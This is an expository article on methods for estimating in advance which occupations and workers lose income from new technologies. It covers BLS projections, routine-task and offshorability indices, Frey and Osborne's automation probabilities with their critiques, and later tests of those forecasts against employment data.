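# Estimating in advance who will lose income from a new technology: methods and track record

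## What an advance estimate has to predict

Before a new technology has spread, economists and government agencies regularly try to estimate which workers, industries and places will lose income because of it. Such an ex ante estimate uses only what people know at the time. A retrospective test, done years later, compares the estimate with what happened. In the meantime people act on these estimates. For example, career counsellors, schools and state governments in the United States plan around the employment projections of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the government's main agency for labour data.

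Those projections look ten years ahead, and one of their clearest misses concerns telemarketers. BLS projected that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7 per cent between 2010 and 2020, but Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, found that it had fallen by almost half. The same round of projections was far more accurate for health care. BLS (2012) expected healthcare support jobs to grow faster than any other group, by 34.5 per cent over the decade, and Atalay found that BLS had correctly projected growth in many medical occupations, including physical therapy aides.

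Both forecasts predict numbers of jobs, not anyone's income. Someone who was a telemarketer in 2010 may have moved to a better-paid job in the same call centre or spent a year out of work, and the number of telemarketers in 2020 would be the same either way.

### From a capability to someone's pay

Several things have to happen between an engineer's demonstration and a change in a worker's pay. A machine becomes able to do a task, firms adopt it and reorganise jobs around it, demand for the occupation rises or falls as a result, and particular people then earn more, less or nothing. A forecaster can go wrong at any of these steps, and being right about one gives little assurance of being right about the next.

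Adoption depends partly on cost. Nissan has used robots heavily in its Japanese car plants but far less in India, where the technology is much the same and labour is cheaper. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on work, lists other things that can slow adoption: missing data, rules on use, managers' beliefs, workers' reluctance to accept the tool, and output that isn't good enough for the next stage of production. It is even harder to see from outside how a firm will reorganise its work. A firm that buys a capable tool may need fewer support staff and more people to check and integrate what the tool produces. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, gives the example of bank tellers, who went from handling cash to serving customers. A list of what a cash machine can do would not have been enough to predict that change.

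Forecasters use three kinds of method, and each covers a different part of this chain. Some researchers build exposure scores, which rate how much of each occupation's work a technology could do. Others survey workers, employers or technical experts. A third group uses input-output models, which start from a table of how much each industry buys from every other industry to make its own output. Economists use these models to estimate how a fall in one industry's sales affects its suppliers. They then convert output into jobs using staffing ratios, the share of an industry's workers in each occupation.

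| Step | Exposure scores | Surveys | Input-output models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine can do the task | Yes, their main subject | Yes, from technical experts | An assumption fed in |
| Firms adopt it | Mostly absent | Yes, from employers | An assumption fed in |
| Firms reorganise the job | Mostly absent | In part, from workers and managers | Only through changed staffing ratios |
| Demand for the occupation changes | Absent | Employers' hiring plans | Yes, their main result |
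| Particular people lose or gain pay | Absent | Workers' own expectations | Absent |

Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the methods for predicting automation and found that most measure whether automation is possible in principle and neglect costs, incentives and changes in workflow. In a partial exception, one group of researchers asked its raters whether it matters that people think the output came from a human, which is a question about adoption. Only the answers to the forecasting surveys included years.

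### Tasks, exposure and displacement

Most of this research studies tasks, which are single activities within a job, such as drafting a letter. It treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks because technology rarely removes a whole occupation at once. Secretaries and software engineers, for example, do very different work than they did forty years ago, but both occupations still exist. American researchers usually take the bundles from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills and working conditions of about 900 occupations, which is based on interviews with workers.

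Exposure is the extent to which a technology could do, or greatly speed up, an occupation's tasks. It is not a forecast of job loss, because a machine may do a task outright, help a worker do it faster, or let a less skilled worker do it. These cases have very different consequences for the person holding the job, but Epoch AI found that much of the literature on measuring automation does not carefully separate them.

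Nearly all the scores rest on the task-based account of automation. In this account, a firm must complete every task its product requires. A carmaker, for example, can't sell a car without a welded chassis or without brakes. For each task, the firm compares the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine and chooses the cheaper. As machines improve or fall in price, some tasks move from workers to machines. Displacement is the loss of work or pay by the people who used to do those tasks.

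Lower costs can offset the work lost to the machine. If the firm passes its saving on, customers buy more, and the firm needs more workers for the tasks the machine cannot do. The size of this increase depends on the demand elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. In an invented example, a translation bureau with 100 translators adopts software that removes 30 per cent of the hours each document needs, and the price of a translation falls by 20 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by 10 per cent and the bureau needs 100 × 0.7 × 1.1 = 77 translators. With an elasticity of 2.5, sales rise by 50 per cent and it needs 105, although the translators' exposure to the software is the same. The break-even point is an elasticity of a little over 2.

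BLS has long reasoned this way about real occupations. BLS's *The 2010–20 job outlook in brief* (2012) gave faster presses as a reason to expect fewer printing machine operators, since customers would not want enough extra printing to keep all the operators busy. It gave underwriting software, which lets loan officers assess applications more quickly, only as a reason to expect slower growth in their number.

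The size of the cost saving matters too. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe "so-so automation", in which the machine is only slightly better than the person. The firm still switches because the machine is a little cheaper, but prices barely fall, so customers buy hardly any more. Workers lose the task and get almost nothing back, so an occupation can fare better when the machine is much better than the person.

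New tasks also appear. App developers and drone pilots do work that did not exist a few decades ago, and Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the labour demand created by new tasks the reinstatement effect. They attribute the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. New tasks give forecasters the most trouble because, unlike the tasks in O\*NET, no one has yet written them down for an analyst to score. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues know of no academic work that systematically tries to predict new occupations. Estimates built on today's tasks therefore tend to count losses more fully than gains.

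The simplest versions of the theory assume that displaced workers move straight into other work, perhaps at a lower wage. In practice, people spend months unemployed, lack the skills for the jobs on offer, or hold out for their old pay. The assumption may be acceptable for estimating how many jobs an occupation will have, but not for estimating who will lose income.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

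A forecast that a technology will hurt an occupation might be about the number of jobs, the average wage, the earnings of incumbent workers (the people already in the occupation when the technology arrives), or the income of their households. These four can move in different directions.

An occupation's employment and wages often move in opposite directions. A tool that makes an expert's skill available to more people can draw new workers into the occupation and lower its pay. A tool that takes over only the least expert tasks can raise pay and reduce employment, because fewer people qualify for the remaining work.

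An occupation's average wage can also rise because lower-paid workers lose their jobs. Suppose an occupation has ten workers, five earning $20,000 a year and five earning $40,000, for an average of $30,000. If the employer dismisses three of the lower-paid workers, the average rises to about $34,300, and anyone who judged the forecast by that average would conclude that the technology had been good for the occupation.

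Employment in an occupation can fall without reducing the earnings of the people already in it, and the simplest way this happens is through retirement. An insurer with 1,000 claims clerks, of whom 30 retire each year, might buy software and stop hiring. Ten years later it would have 700 clerks. A forecast of a 30 per cent fall in employment would have been correct, but no clerk would have lost any pay. Any loss would fall on people who would otherwise have become clerks, and they do not appear in the occupation's records.

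Telemarketing shows that the example is realistic. According to O\*NET's *National Employment Trends*, the United States had 67,400 telemarketers in 2024, and BLS projects 52,500 by 2034, a fall of 22 per cent, with 6,500 openings a year. If employers fill those openings while the occupation shrinks by about 1,500 jobs a year, then roughly 8,000 people must be leaving it annually, and employers could reach the lower total by leaving fewer than one in five of those jobs unfilled. For this reason, BLS (2010) warned readers of its projections that job opportunities depend on how many people retire or move on as well as on job growth. The decline therefore does not require layoffs, but some of the 8,000 may be leaving because they now earn little in commission.

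The choice of data can determine which outcome a study measures without anyone noticing. Many recent studies of AI use job advertisements, which are plentiful and quick to collect. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which uses them, acknowledges that they show what employers want when they hire and do not directly measure what happens to workers already in the job. In the insurer's case, advertisements for clerks would have dropped to zero in the first year.

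A new technology's effect on household income is even less direct, since that income also depends on a partner's earnings, benefits, taxes and savings. If one member of a couple loses a $30,000 job and the other goes from part-time to full-time work, they may end the year about where they started, while a single parent who loses the same job will be worse off.

### How to score an estimate

The loosest test is whether the occupations a forecaster ranked near the top of the list fared worse than those near the bottom. Most exposure scores are only relative ratings, so it isn't fair to test them on much more than this. Forecasts can still fail this test. BLS reports that its 2008–18 projections correctly picked which occupations would grow faster than the economy 52 per cent of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

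An estimate can get the direction of change right and the size wrong. For 2014–24, BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the agency projected the right direction for 86 per cent of occupational groups, but the average occupation grew by 12.9 per cent when BLS had projected 6.5. A government budgeting for retraining needs to know the size of the change, while a student choosing between two courses may need only a ranking of occupations.

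Timing gets less attention than it deserves. Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, predicted in 2012 that self-driving cars would be widely available within five years. They were not, and a taxi driver who had retrained because of the prediction would have given up years of earnings unnecessarily. Forecasters who give no date avoid this kind of error, but no evidence can contradict their forecasts.

Economists most often report the share of variation explained, or R², which runs from 0 to 100 per cent. Occupations grow at different rates, and R² measures how much of that spread a predictor accounts for:

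R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average)

Researchers usually calculate R² by fitting the best straight line between forecasts and outcomes and measuring the errors from that line, so forecasts can score well even if they are consistently too large or too small. A forecaster who predicted exactly half the true change for every occupation would score 100 per cent. R² also depends on how finely the researcher divides the workforce. Atalay found that BLS projections explained about a quarter of the variation across 100 broad occupational groups in the 2010s, and notes that every predictor did worse on finer groups. Atalay measured each group's share of the workforce, which can shrink even while the group gains jobs.

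These numbers mean little without a baseline. BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* therefore compares the agency's projections with naïve models, which are deliberately crude forecasts. The naïve model for industries continues the employment trend of the previous ten years, and the one for occupations assumes that each will keep its current share of all jobs.

The case of telemarketers shows how much the choice of crude forecast matters. BLS's *1999 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* put their number at 485,650, and its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* put it at 354,000. A straight line through those two points reaches about 140,000 in 2020. BLS counted 117,610 in May 2020, even though the definition of the job had by then widened to include people who ask for donations. The straight line would have been much more accurate than BLS's *Employment Projections*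 (2012), which forecast growth, and both earlier counts were available years before that forecast. Assuming that telemarketers would keep a constant share of all jobs would have been less accurate than the BLS forecast. That assumption implies growth of 14.3 per cent over the decade, the rate BLS expected for total employment and about twice the rate it projected for telemarketers.

A single occupation, chosen because the forecast for it failed, is not a fair test of extending past trends. That method also has a weakness that matters more here than in most forecasting. It can only continue a change that has already begun, and a technology that few firms have bought has not yet produced a trend to extend. In those cases, the only crude forecast available may be that each occupation will keep its share of employment. Compared with that forecast, BLS's 2014–24 projections were more accurate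 for 475 detailed occupations and less accurate for 345.

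## How occupations were scored before language models

Forecasters can compare a technology with what people do at work, even when it is too new for employment figures to show a trend. From 2003, researchers did this for ordinary computers, work sent abroad over the internet, and then machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They gave each occupation a number, usually after reading its entry in O\*NET or its predecessor, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles.

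### Routine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line is routine, and so is much of the calculating that bookkeepers used to do. Driving through city traffic was not routine in 2003, because nobody could write down the rules drivers follow, although most adults drive without much thought. They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks and to make people more productive in others. A searchable database, for instance, helps a lawyer do better research.

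To measure this, Autor and colleagues used the Dictionary, for which government examiners had visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 scales. They picked five of the scales. Two stood for routine work. One rated how far a job requires keeping to set limits, tolerances or standards, and the other rated how much finger dexterity it needs, which they took as a sign of routine manual work. The other three stood for non-routine work and rated directing and planning activities, mathematical reasoning, and coordination of eye, hand and foot. None of the five measures routineness directly.

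As a check, they found that industries with a lot of routine work in 1960 had, on average, gone on to buy more computers. An industry whose routine share was ten percentage points higher than another's in 1960 ranked, on average, about 19 percentiles higher in computer use by 1997. But the routine share explained only a tenth of the variation between industries.

Autor and Dorn (2013) turned the same five scales into one score for each occupation, routine task intensity (RTI):

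RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

Here "routine" is the average of the two routine ratings, "abstract" is the average of the planning and mathematics ratings, and "manual" is the coordination rating. A job scores high when it involves much routine work and little manual or abstract work. In an invented example, a clerk rated 8 for routine, 1 for manual and 2 for abstract work scores ln 8 − ln 1 − ln 2 = 1.39. A manager rated 2 for routine, 1 for manual and 8 for abstract work scores −1.39.

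### Work that could move abroad

Better communications can put people out of work without automating anything, because an employer can hire someone in another country to do the same job. *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder, 2007) ranked 817 occupations by how easily their work could be moved abroad. The best-known automation scores copied this approach.

Blinder argued that offshoring depends on whether a service can reach a distant customer without losing much quality. Work that meets this criterion need not be routine. For example, a pharmaceutical company could employ its scientists in India, but it could not reduce their work to a set of rules.

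Blinder sorted the occupations with up to three questions. An occupation scored between 0 and 25 if the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States, as dentists and taxi drivers do. It scored between 76 and 100 if the worker did not have to be at a particular place or near colleagues, as with programmers and reservation agents. The rest, such as factory workers, scored between 26 and 50 if the whole workplace had to be in the United States, and between 51 and 75 if it did not. Blinder and a research assistant then read the O\*NET entries and chose an exact score by judgement. Financial analysts got 76 and sales managers 26.

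Blinder estimated that 22 to 29 per cent of American jobs were or would become offshorable within a decade or two. The lower figure counts occupations scored 51 or more on his index, which held 28.9 million of the 130.3 million jobs. The higher figure adds those scored 26 to 50. Blinder warned that the index only ranks occupations, so a score of 95 does not mean a 95 per cent chance that a job will move offshore.

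Blinder chose to rely on judgement after trying to compute a score mechanically from O\*NET and giving up. One O\*NET rating that looked useful was the importance of communicating with people outside the organisation, but it is high for telemarketers and editors, who do this by telephone and email. Someone reading the entry can take that into account in a way that a formula cannot.

An earlier formula by J. Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer produced odder results. They reasoned that a service must be tradable if a few cities produce it for the whole country, so they measured how geographically concentrated each occupation was. They rated lawyers and judges 96 per cent tradable and data entry keyers, who work everywhere, 7 per cent. In *Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs* (2010), they conceded that manicurists also cluster in big cities and are in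 no danger from abroad. They built a second index from eleven O\*NET work activities. Five, such as processing information and using computers, raised an occupation's score, and the other six, such as caring for others and thinking creatively, lowered it. For each activity, they gave its importance to the job a weight of three-quarters and the level of skill it required a weight of one-quarter. Mathematical technicians scored highest and barbers lowest. When they divided each measure into three classes, only 41 per cent of occupations fell into the same class on both.

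Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, used a household survey instead, basing some measures on workers' own answers and others on professional coders' judgements of the jobs. Every measure put the offshorable share near 25 per cent, but their three preferred measures agreed with one another only 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Two methods can therefore give the same national total yet disagree about a fifth or more of individual jobs, which is a serious problem for identifying the people at risk. Economic Innovation Group's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2023) later found no link between high offshorability and greater job loss, though the same jobs did increasingly become remote.

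### Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent

By 2013, machines could do some tasks that fell outside the definition of routine. Levy and Murnane, two of the economists who proposed that definition, had doubted in 2004 that anyone could find the rules a driver follows when turning left across oncoming traffic. In October 2010, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 University of Oxford working paper that a journal published in 2017, used four steps to score how susceptible occupations were to automation by machines that learn from data.

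Frey and Osborne began by labelling 70 occupations by hand with a group of machine learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. They chose the occupations they felt most confident about and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do each job, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 only if the group thought all of its tasks were automatable, and otherwise a 0. The 37 occupations labelled 1 included cashiers, taxi drivers and sewing machine operators, and the 33 labelled 0 included surgeons, waiters and the clergy.

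Next they described every occupation by nine O\*NET traits, chosen to represent three things that engineers found hard to build:

| Engineering bottleneck | O\*NET traits |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; work in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; knowledge of fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

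For most traits, O\*NET rates the level a job requires and gives examples of different levels. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level and performing open-heart surgery a high one.

The third step was to fit a statistical model linking the nine traits to the 70 labels. The model gives each occupation an underlying score *f*, which can be any number, and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1:

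P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

Frey and Osborne calculated *f* from the traits using a Gaussian process, a flexible method that gives similar scores to occupations with similar traits and lets the effect of one trait depend on the others. They fitted it to half of the labelled occupations, used it to predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the model scored the first higher about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a simpler model. This shows that the labels follow a pattern in the traits, but if the researchers were wrong about what machines could do, the model would reproduce their mistakes.

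Finally, they applied the model to all 702 occupations for which they had data and called a probability above 0.7 high risk. These high-risk occupations accounted for 47 per cent of American jobs. Another 19 per cent of jobs were in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33 per cent were in occupations below 0.3. The high-risk group included telemarketers, whose numbers BLS then expected to grow.

### What the headline depends on

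The 0.7 cutoff does not follow from the method. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, recounted the jobs using different cutoffs. They also tried two simpler models, fitted to the same 70 labels and nine traits. Their count, which covers only employees, gives 48 per cent at the 0.7 cutoff, close to the original 47 per cent.

| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Simple logistic model | Logistic model with curves and interactions |
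|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.70 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.90 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

With Frey and Osborne's own probabilities, the share of jobs at high risk falls from 64 per cent at a cut-off of 0.5 to 31 per cent at 0.9. Raising the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.95 removes more than 14 per cent of all jobs from the high-risk group, and it is hard to see what a difference of 0.05 means when the labels were only 0 or 1. The share also depends on the choice of model, ranging from 17 to 47 per cent across the three models at a cut-off of 0.95.

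The count also includes either everyone in an occupation or no one, so raising the score for cashiers from 0.69 to 0.71 would add every cashier. But people with the same job title do different mixes of tasks, and estimates based on workers' own reports of their tasks put the share of American jobs at risk as low as 9 per cent.

Most of the 702 probabilities lie close to 0 or 1. Frey and Osborne read this as a forecast of two waves of automation. Occupations near 1 would go fairly soon, and a second wave would follow a "technological plateau" that lasted until engineers solved the problems of creative and social intelligence. Coelli and Borland's explanation is more convincing. The formula for P squeezes a wide range of underlying scores into the two ends of the scale. A score of 3 becomes 0.95 and a score of 5 becomes 0.99, while only scores between about −0.85 and 0.85 produce a probability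 from 0.3 to 0.7. The labels, split almost evenly between 0 and 1, then pull the fitted scores away from zero in both directions. The selection of clear cases probably adds to the effect, since the training data included no occupation that the researchers had marked as half automatable. A probability of 0.95 therefore indicates how surely an occupation resembles those labelled 1, not when it will be automated.

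### Were the labels right?

Everything after the first step depends on the 70 labels, and Coelli and Borland found several of them hard to defend. The group labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable. O\*NET's task list for that occupation includes interviewing workers, advising management on operations and designing accounting systems, and no machine did these things in 2013. Coelli and Borland also argued in 2019 that AI would not take over interpreting a company's records. That part of their objection looks weaker now, but the group was asked about the equipment of 2013.

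Coelli and Borland also objected to the condition "given enough data", because it made the labellers assume that someone had already collected the information, which is a large part of many skilled jobs. Of the 13 professional and technical occupations labelled automatable, 12 had average or higher O\*NET ratings for getting information. Frey and Osborne also didn't explain how they combined the researchers' opinions into a single label, so nobody could repeat the exercise exactly. Coelli and Borland suspect that machine learning specialists overestimate the reach of their own field, which is plausible, but they have no direct evidence about this group.

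The dexterity results are a more damaging problem because they conflict with the method's own premise. Frey and Osborne named manual dexterity as something that holds automation back, so occupations that need more of it should have lower probabilities of automation. In their results, the average manual dexterity rating instead rises with risk, from 22 out of 100 for low-risk occupations to 34 for medium-risk ones and 36 for high-risk ones.

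Coelli and Borland traced how the model could give high automation probabilities to jobs that need skilled hands. Among the 70 labelled occupations, dexterity had no clear connection with the label, while social and creative traits had a strong one. Jobs that need skilled hands tend to need less negotiation and originality, so a model that ties low social and creative demands to automation gives those jobs high probabilities. When Coelli and Borland replaced the Gaussian process with simpler models, the pattern weakened but did not go away, which suggests that the labels caused it. For example, the group had labelled sewing machine operators and assemblers of electrical equipment automatable, though both jobs need nimble fingers. Autor and colleagues would not have found this strange, since they had used finger dexterity as a sign of routine manual work that machines take over, whereas the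 group had treated much the same trait as a barrier to automation.

Coelli and Borland also question whether the model can represent a bottleneck. If a job requires one thing that machines cannot do, no machine can do the whole job, however easy the rest is. But a model that weighs nine traits against one another may let a trait that is easy to automate make up for one that is impossible to automate.

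Frey and Osborne had already answered the charge that they predicted mass job losses in their 2013 paper, where they wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They estimated the share of 2010's jobs that machines could technically do over some unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two", and acknowledged leaving out the price of labour, regulation, public resistance, and changes to the content of a job that fall short of full automation. This fairly answers the objection that nearly half of American jobs have not disappeared. It does not answer the criticisms about accountants and the dexterity ratings, which concern the estimate of technical potential itself. Frey and Osborne were also less cautious elsewhere in the paper, where they described the high-probability occupations as likely to be replaced by computers "relatively soon".

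### Machine learning and patents

Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock (2018) scored individual work activities for their suitability for machine learning, instead of asking whether a whole occupation was automatable. According to Epoch AI, crowdsourced raters judged O\*NET's work activities against a list of 23 items, and the researchers built up occupation scores from the answers. The list grew out of a 2017 article by Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, whose criteria included whether software has plenty of examples to learn from, whether clear feedback is available on the result, and whether the task needs long chains of reasoning. A reader who disagrees with a score can see which criterion is responsible, which is impossible with a yes-or-no label from a workshop. However, the criteria describe one generation of technology. The need for long chains of reasoning was a sensible reason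 to rate a task as unsuitable for machine learning in 2017, but it no longer is.

The results included no figure equivalent to the 47 per cent. According to the summary in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025), most occupations included some suitable tasks but few consisted entirely of them, so employers would usually have to redesign jobs to benefit.

Michael Webb (2019) scored occupations using patents instead of human raters. According to Epoch AI, his program extracted verb-noun pairs from patent texts and looked for similar pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. A hypothetical patent for a system that "detects defects" would count towards the score of an occupation whose tasks include detecting defects in cloth. The more an occupation's tasks overlap with the patents, the higher its exposure. Webb scored each occupation separately for AI, software and industrial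 robots, so researchers can check the scores for the two older technologies against what has already happened.

Patents record what inventors are working on, so they depend less on anyone's opinion of the future. But a patent need not describe a machine that works well or that any firm wants to buy. Matching words is also an imprecise way to link patents to work, and different ways of scoring AI exposure give very different answers. Schaal reports a correlation of 0.31 between Webb's scores and a measure based on AI's results on standard tests, so one set of scores accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

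### Low-paid and high-paid work

Different measures give high scores to quite different workers. Middle-paid office and factory work typically has high routine task intensity. Blinder found little or no correlation between offshorability and pay or education, although the most offshorable occupations already paid less than others to workers with similar education. Jensen and Kletzer, using an index of work activities, found that the more offshorable occupations paid more and employed more graduates.

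Frey and Osborne's probabilities fall steadily as pay and education rise. They concluded that computers, having reduced middle-paid employment, would now mainly replace low-paid workers. Coelli and Borland's breakdown of the probabilities helps to explain this conclusion. Frey and Osborne put 81 per cent of routine office and sales employment at high risk and only 12 per cent of managerial, professional and technical employment, close to what the older routine classification would suggest. They departed from that classification by also putting about half of employment in food preparation, cleaning, personal care and similar services at high risk. These jobs count as non-routine manual work, and many are badly paid.

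By contrast, Webb's AI scores rise with pay, except among the very highest earners. Epoch AI found that the AI-focused measures generally rated managers and professionals as more exposed than the older measures of automation did. Much of the disagreement comes from Frey and Osborne's assumption that a high degree of originality or social skill would protect a job for decades.

Routine task intensity is the score economists still use regularly, mostly to study the effects of computers and robots. Coelli and Borland recommended going back to it after finding that it tracked later changes in employment better than Frey and Osborne's probabilities. It depends on job descriptions from the 1970s, so it leaves out more occupations as new ones emerge. Coelli and Borland could not score the occupations that had emerged since then, which held 4 per cent of employment in 2013 and were concentrated in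 information technology and medicine.

Other researchers applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities to Australia, Germany, Japan, South Africa and, for the World Bank, 40 developing countries, so all of these estimates depend on the same 70 labels. Researchers now use the probabilities, like suitability for machine learning and Webb's measure, mainly for comparison with scores designed around language models. Schaal's index rates management, science and engineering occupations as the most exposed, and Schaal found no positive relationship between it and the indices that came before language models.

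## What happened to the occupations scored as high-risk

By the late 2010s, economists had several years of employment figures to compare with the scores. Most of them tested Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and their conclusions differ more than one would expect from studies of the same numbers.

### Two tests of the same probabilities

Coelli and Borland matched the probabilities for 701 detailed occupations with BLS employment counts for 2013 and 2018, weighting each occupation by its number of jobs in 2013. Employment in the high-risk occupations, those scored 0.7 or above, grew by about 7.4 per cent over the five years, compared with 10.9 per cent in the other occupations. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

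The exact probabilities predicted growth better than the division at 0.7. On the best-fitting line, growth falls from 13.0 per cent for an occupation scored 0 to 6.4 per cent for one scored 1. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the line explains only 2.4 per cent of the variation in growth.

Coelli and Borland then checked whether the probabilities would help a forecaster who already knew which jobs were routine. They sorted the occupations into four categories: professional and managerial work, routine office and sales work, routine manual work, and service work such as cleaning and security. Employment grew by about 1 per cent in office and sales work and by 11 or 12 per cent in each of the other categories. The four categories alone explained 8.2 per cent of the variation, and adding Frey and Osborne's probabilities raised this only to 8.4 per cent. The difference between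 an occupation scored 0 and one scored 1 shrank from 6.6 percentage points to 2.7 when the comparison was made within a category, and the remaining difference could easily be chance.

These results are strong evidence against the probabilities but only modest support for the routine categories. The categories explain less than 10 per cent of the variation, and only office and sales work lagged. Factory and machine-operator jobs grew about as fast as managerial and professional jobs, although the theory treats them as among the most likely to be replaced.

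A single occupation can move these averages. Frey and Osborne rated personal care aides as high-risk, and the number of aides rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million in the five years. That increase accounts for nearly a fifth of the jobs gained by all high-risk occupations, which was a little under 5 million. Without aides, the high-risk group would have grown by about 6 per cent.

Coelli and Borland also examined manual dexterity. Frey and Osborne had called it a barrier to automation, but in their results it went with higher risk scores. Occupations in the lowest third for dexterity and cramped working positions grew 6.3 points more slowly than those in the middle third, as one would expect if these demands protect jobs. Adding this information to the probabilities raised the variation explained from 2.4 to 5.8 per cent. The evidence is partial, because the top third did not grow faster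 than the middle third, but it suggests that Frey and Osborne's reasoning about dexterity was better than the labels they gave to occupations.

Atalay judged the probabilities more favourably, after combining the occupations into 100 broad groups and measuring how each group's share of the workforce changed between 2010 and 2019. On the best-fitting line, a group's share grew by 10.5 per cent if it scored 0 and shrank by 12.2 per cent if it scored 1. The probabilities explained 18.5 per cent of the variation in growth. BLS projections explained 25.6 per cent, and adding the probabilities raised that by 8.3 percentage points.

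Share of the variation in growth that each predictor explained:

| Predictor | 701 detailed occupations, 2013–18 | 701 detailed occupations, 2010–18 | 100 broad groups, 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probabilities | 2.4% | 1.0% | 18.5% |
| Four routine and non-routine categories | 8.2% | 6.2% | Not tested |
| Categories and probabilities together | 8.4% | 6.3% | Not tested |
| BLS projections | Not tested | Not tested | 25.6% |
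| BLS projections and probabilities together | Not tested | Not tested | 33.9% |
| Offshorability index | Not tested | Not tested | 6.5% |

### Why the verdicts differ

Coelli and Borland repeated their test for 2010 to 2018, almost the same period as Atalay's, and the probabilities explained even less, so the choice of years is not the reason for the different results.

Atalay measured shares of the workforce, while Coelli and Borland measured numbers of jobs. This makes no difference to the percentages in the table, because the conversion from one to the other is the same for every occupation:

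growth in share = (1 + growth in jobs) ÷ (1 + growth in total employment) − 1

Coelli and Borland's figures imply that total employment grew by about 9.2 per cent between 2013 and 2018. Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by 7.4 per cent, so their share of all jobs fell from 48.3 per cent to about 47.5 per cent.

The level of detail matters more. Employment in a single detailed occupation fluctuates for many reasons unrelated to automation, such as a change in the law or one large employer's bad year. Grouping occupations cancels out many of these fluctuations and makes broad differences, such as the one between health care and office work, easier to see. This is probably why every predictor in Atalay's study did worse on finer groups.

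Weighting probably contributed as well. In Coelli and Borland's test, the 1.14 million personal care aides counted 20 times as much as an occupation with 57,000 workers. Atalay mentions no weights, so each of the 100 groups presumably counted equally. Neither study includes the other's version of the test, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 1.0 and 18.5 per cent comes from weighting and how much from the level of detail.

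The two studies also judged the probabilities against different benchmarks. Atalay found that Frey and Osborne's probabilities had a correlation of 0.79 with a measure of how routine each occupation is, but only −0.31 with the BLS projections. The probabilities can therefore improve a BLS forecast while adding almost nothing to a measure of routine work, so the two findings are compatible.

The improvement from adding Frey and Osborne's probabilities could be useful to someone who has only the BLS projections. BLS expected financial clerks and supervisors of sales workers to decline at similar rates between 2019 and 2029. When Atalay added the probabilities, the forecast decline became 12 per cent faster for the clerks than for the supervisors.

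### Other countries and later years

The OECD paper *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) made a similar comparison across 21 countries. It found that over roughly a decade employment grew by 6 per cent in high-risk jobs and by 18 per cent in low-risk ones. It also found that countries with more automation risk in 2012 had faster employment growth afterwards. These findings are compatible because a country's overall job growth depends on factors such as its population and its recovery from recession, which a ranking of occupations does not measure.

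In *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation* (2020), Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, tested only Frey and Osborne's 70 hand-made labels, which it assigned to the broad occupational groups in the Irish labour force survey. Between 2013 and 2018, the groups that counted as fully automatable lost an average of 2 per cent of their share of employment, but almost 40 per cent of these groups grew. (The abstract wrongly gives this as an increase of almost 40 per cent.) The other labelled groups generally did better.

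The matching was rough. Sheet metal workers, for example, represented all metal workers and machine mechanics. Cedefop also tried a second set of scores that accounted for the tasks and skills workers reported. Groups with higher scores again tended to grow more slowly, but the pattern is hard to see once a few unusual groups are excluded.

In a 2022 article for BLS, Michael Handel looked up 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples of vulnerable work. Total employment in these occupations grew 7.5 per cent, from 31.2 million jobs in 2008 to 33.5 million in 2018, compared with 6.6 per cent for all jobs.

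Handel divided the list according to whether older computer technology had already affected the work. Employment grew by 13.9 per cent in the ten occupations threatened mainly by new robots and AI, including truck drivers, translators and fast food workers. It grew by only 2.7 per cent in the other 17, including cashiers, loan officers and reporters, which office software and the internet had already affected. Authors choose vivid examples, so the list is not a representative sample of any score's predictions. But as a group, the occupations most often described as doomed had kept pace with the economy.

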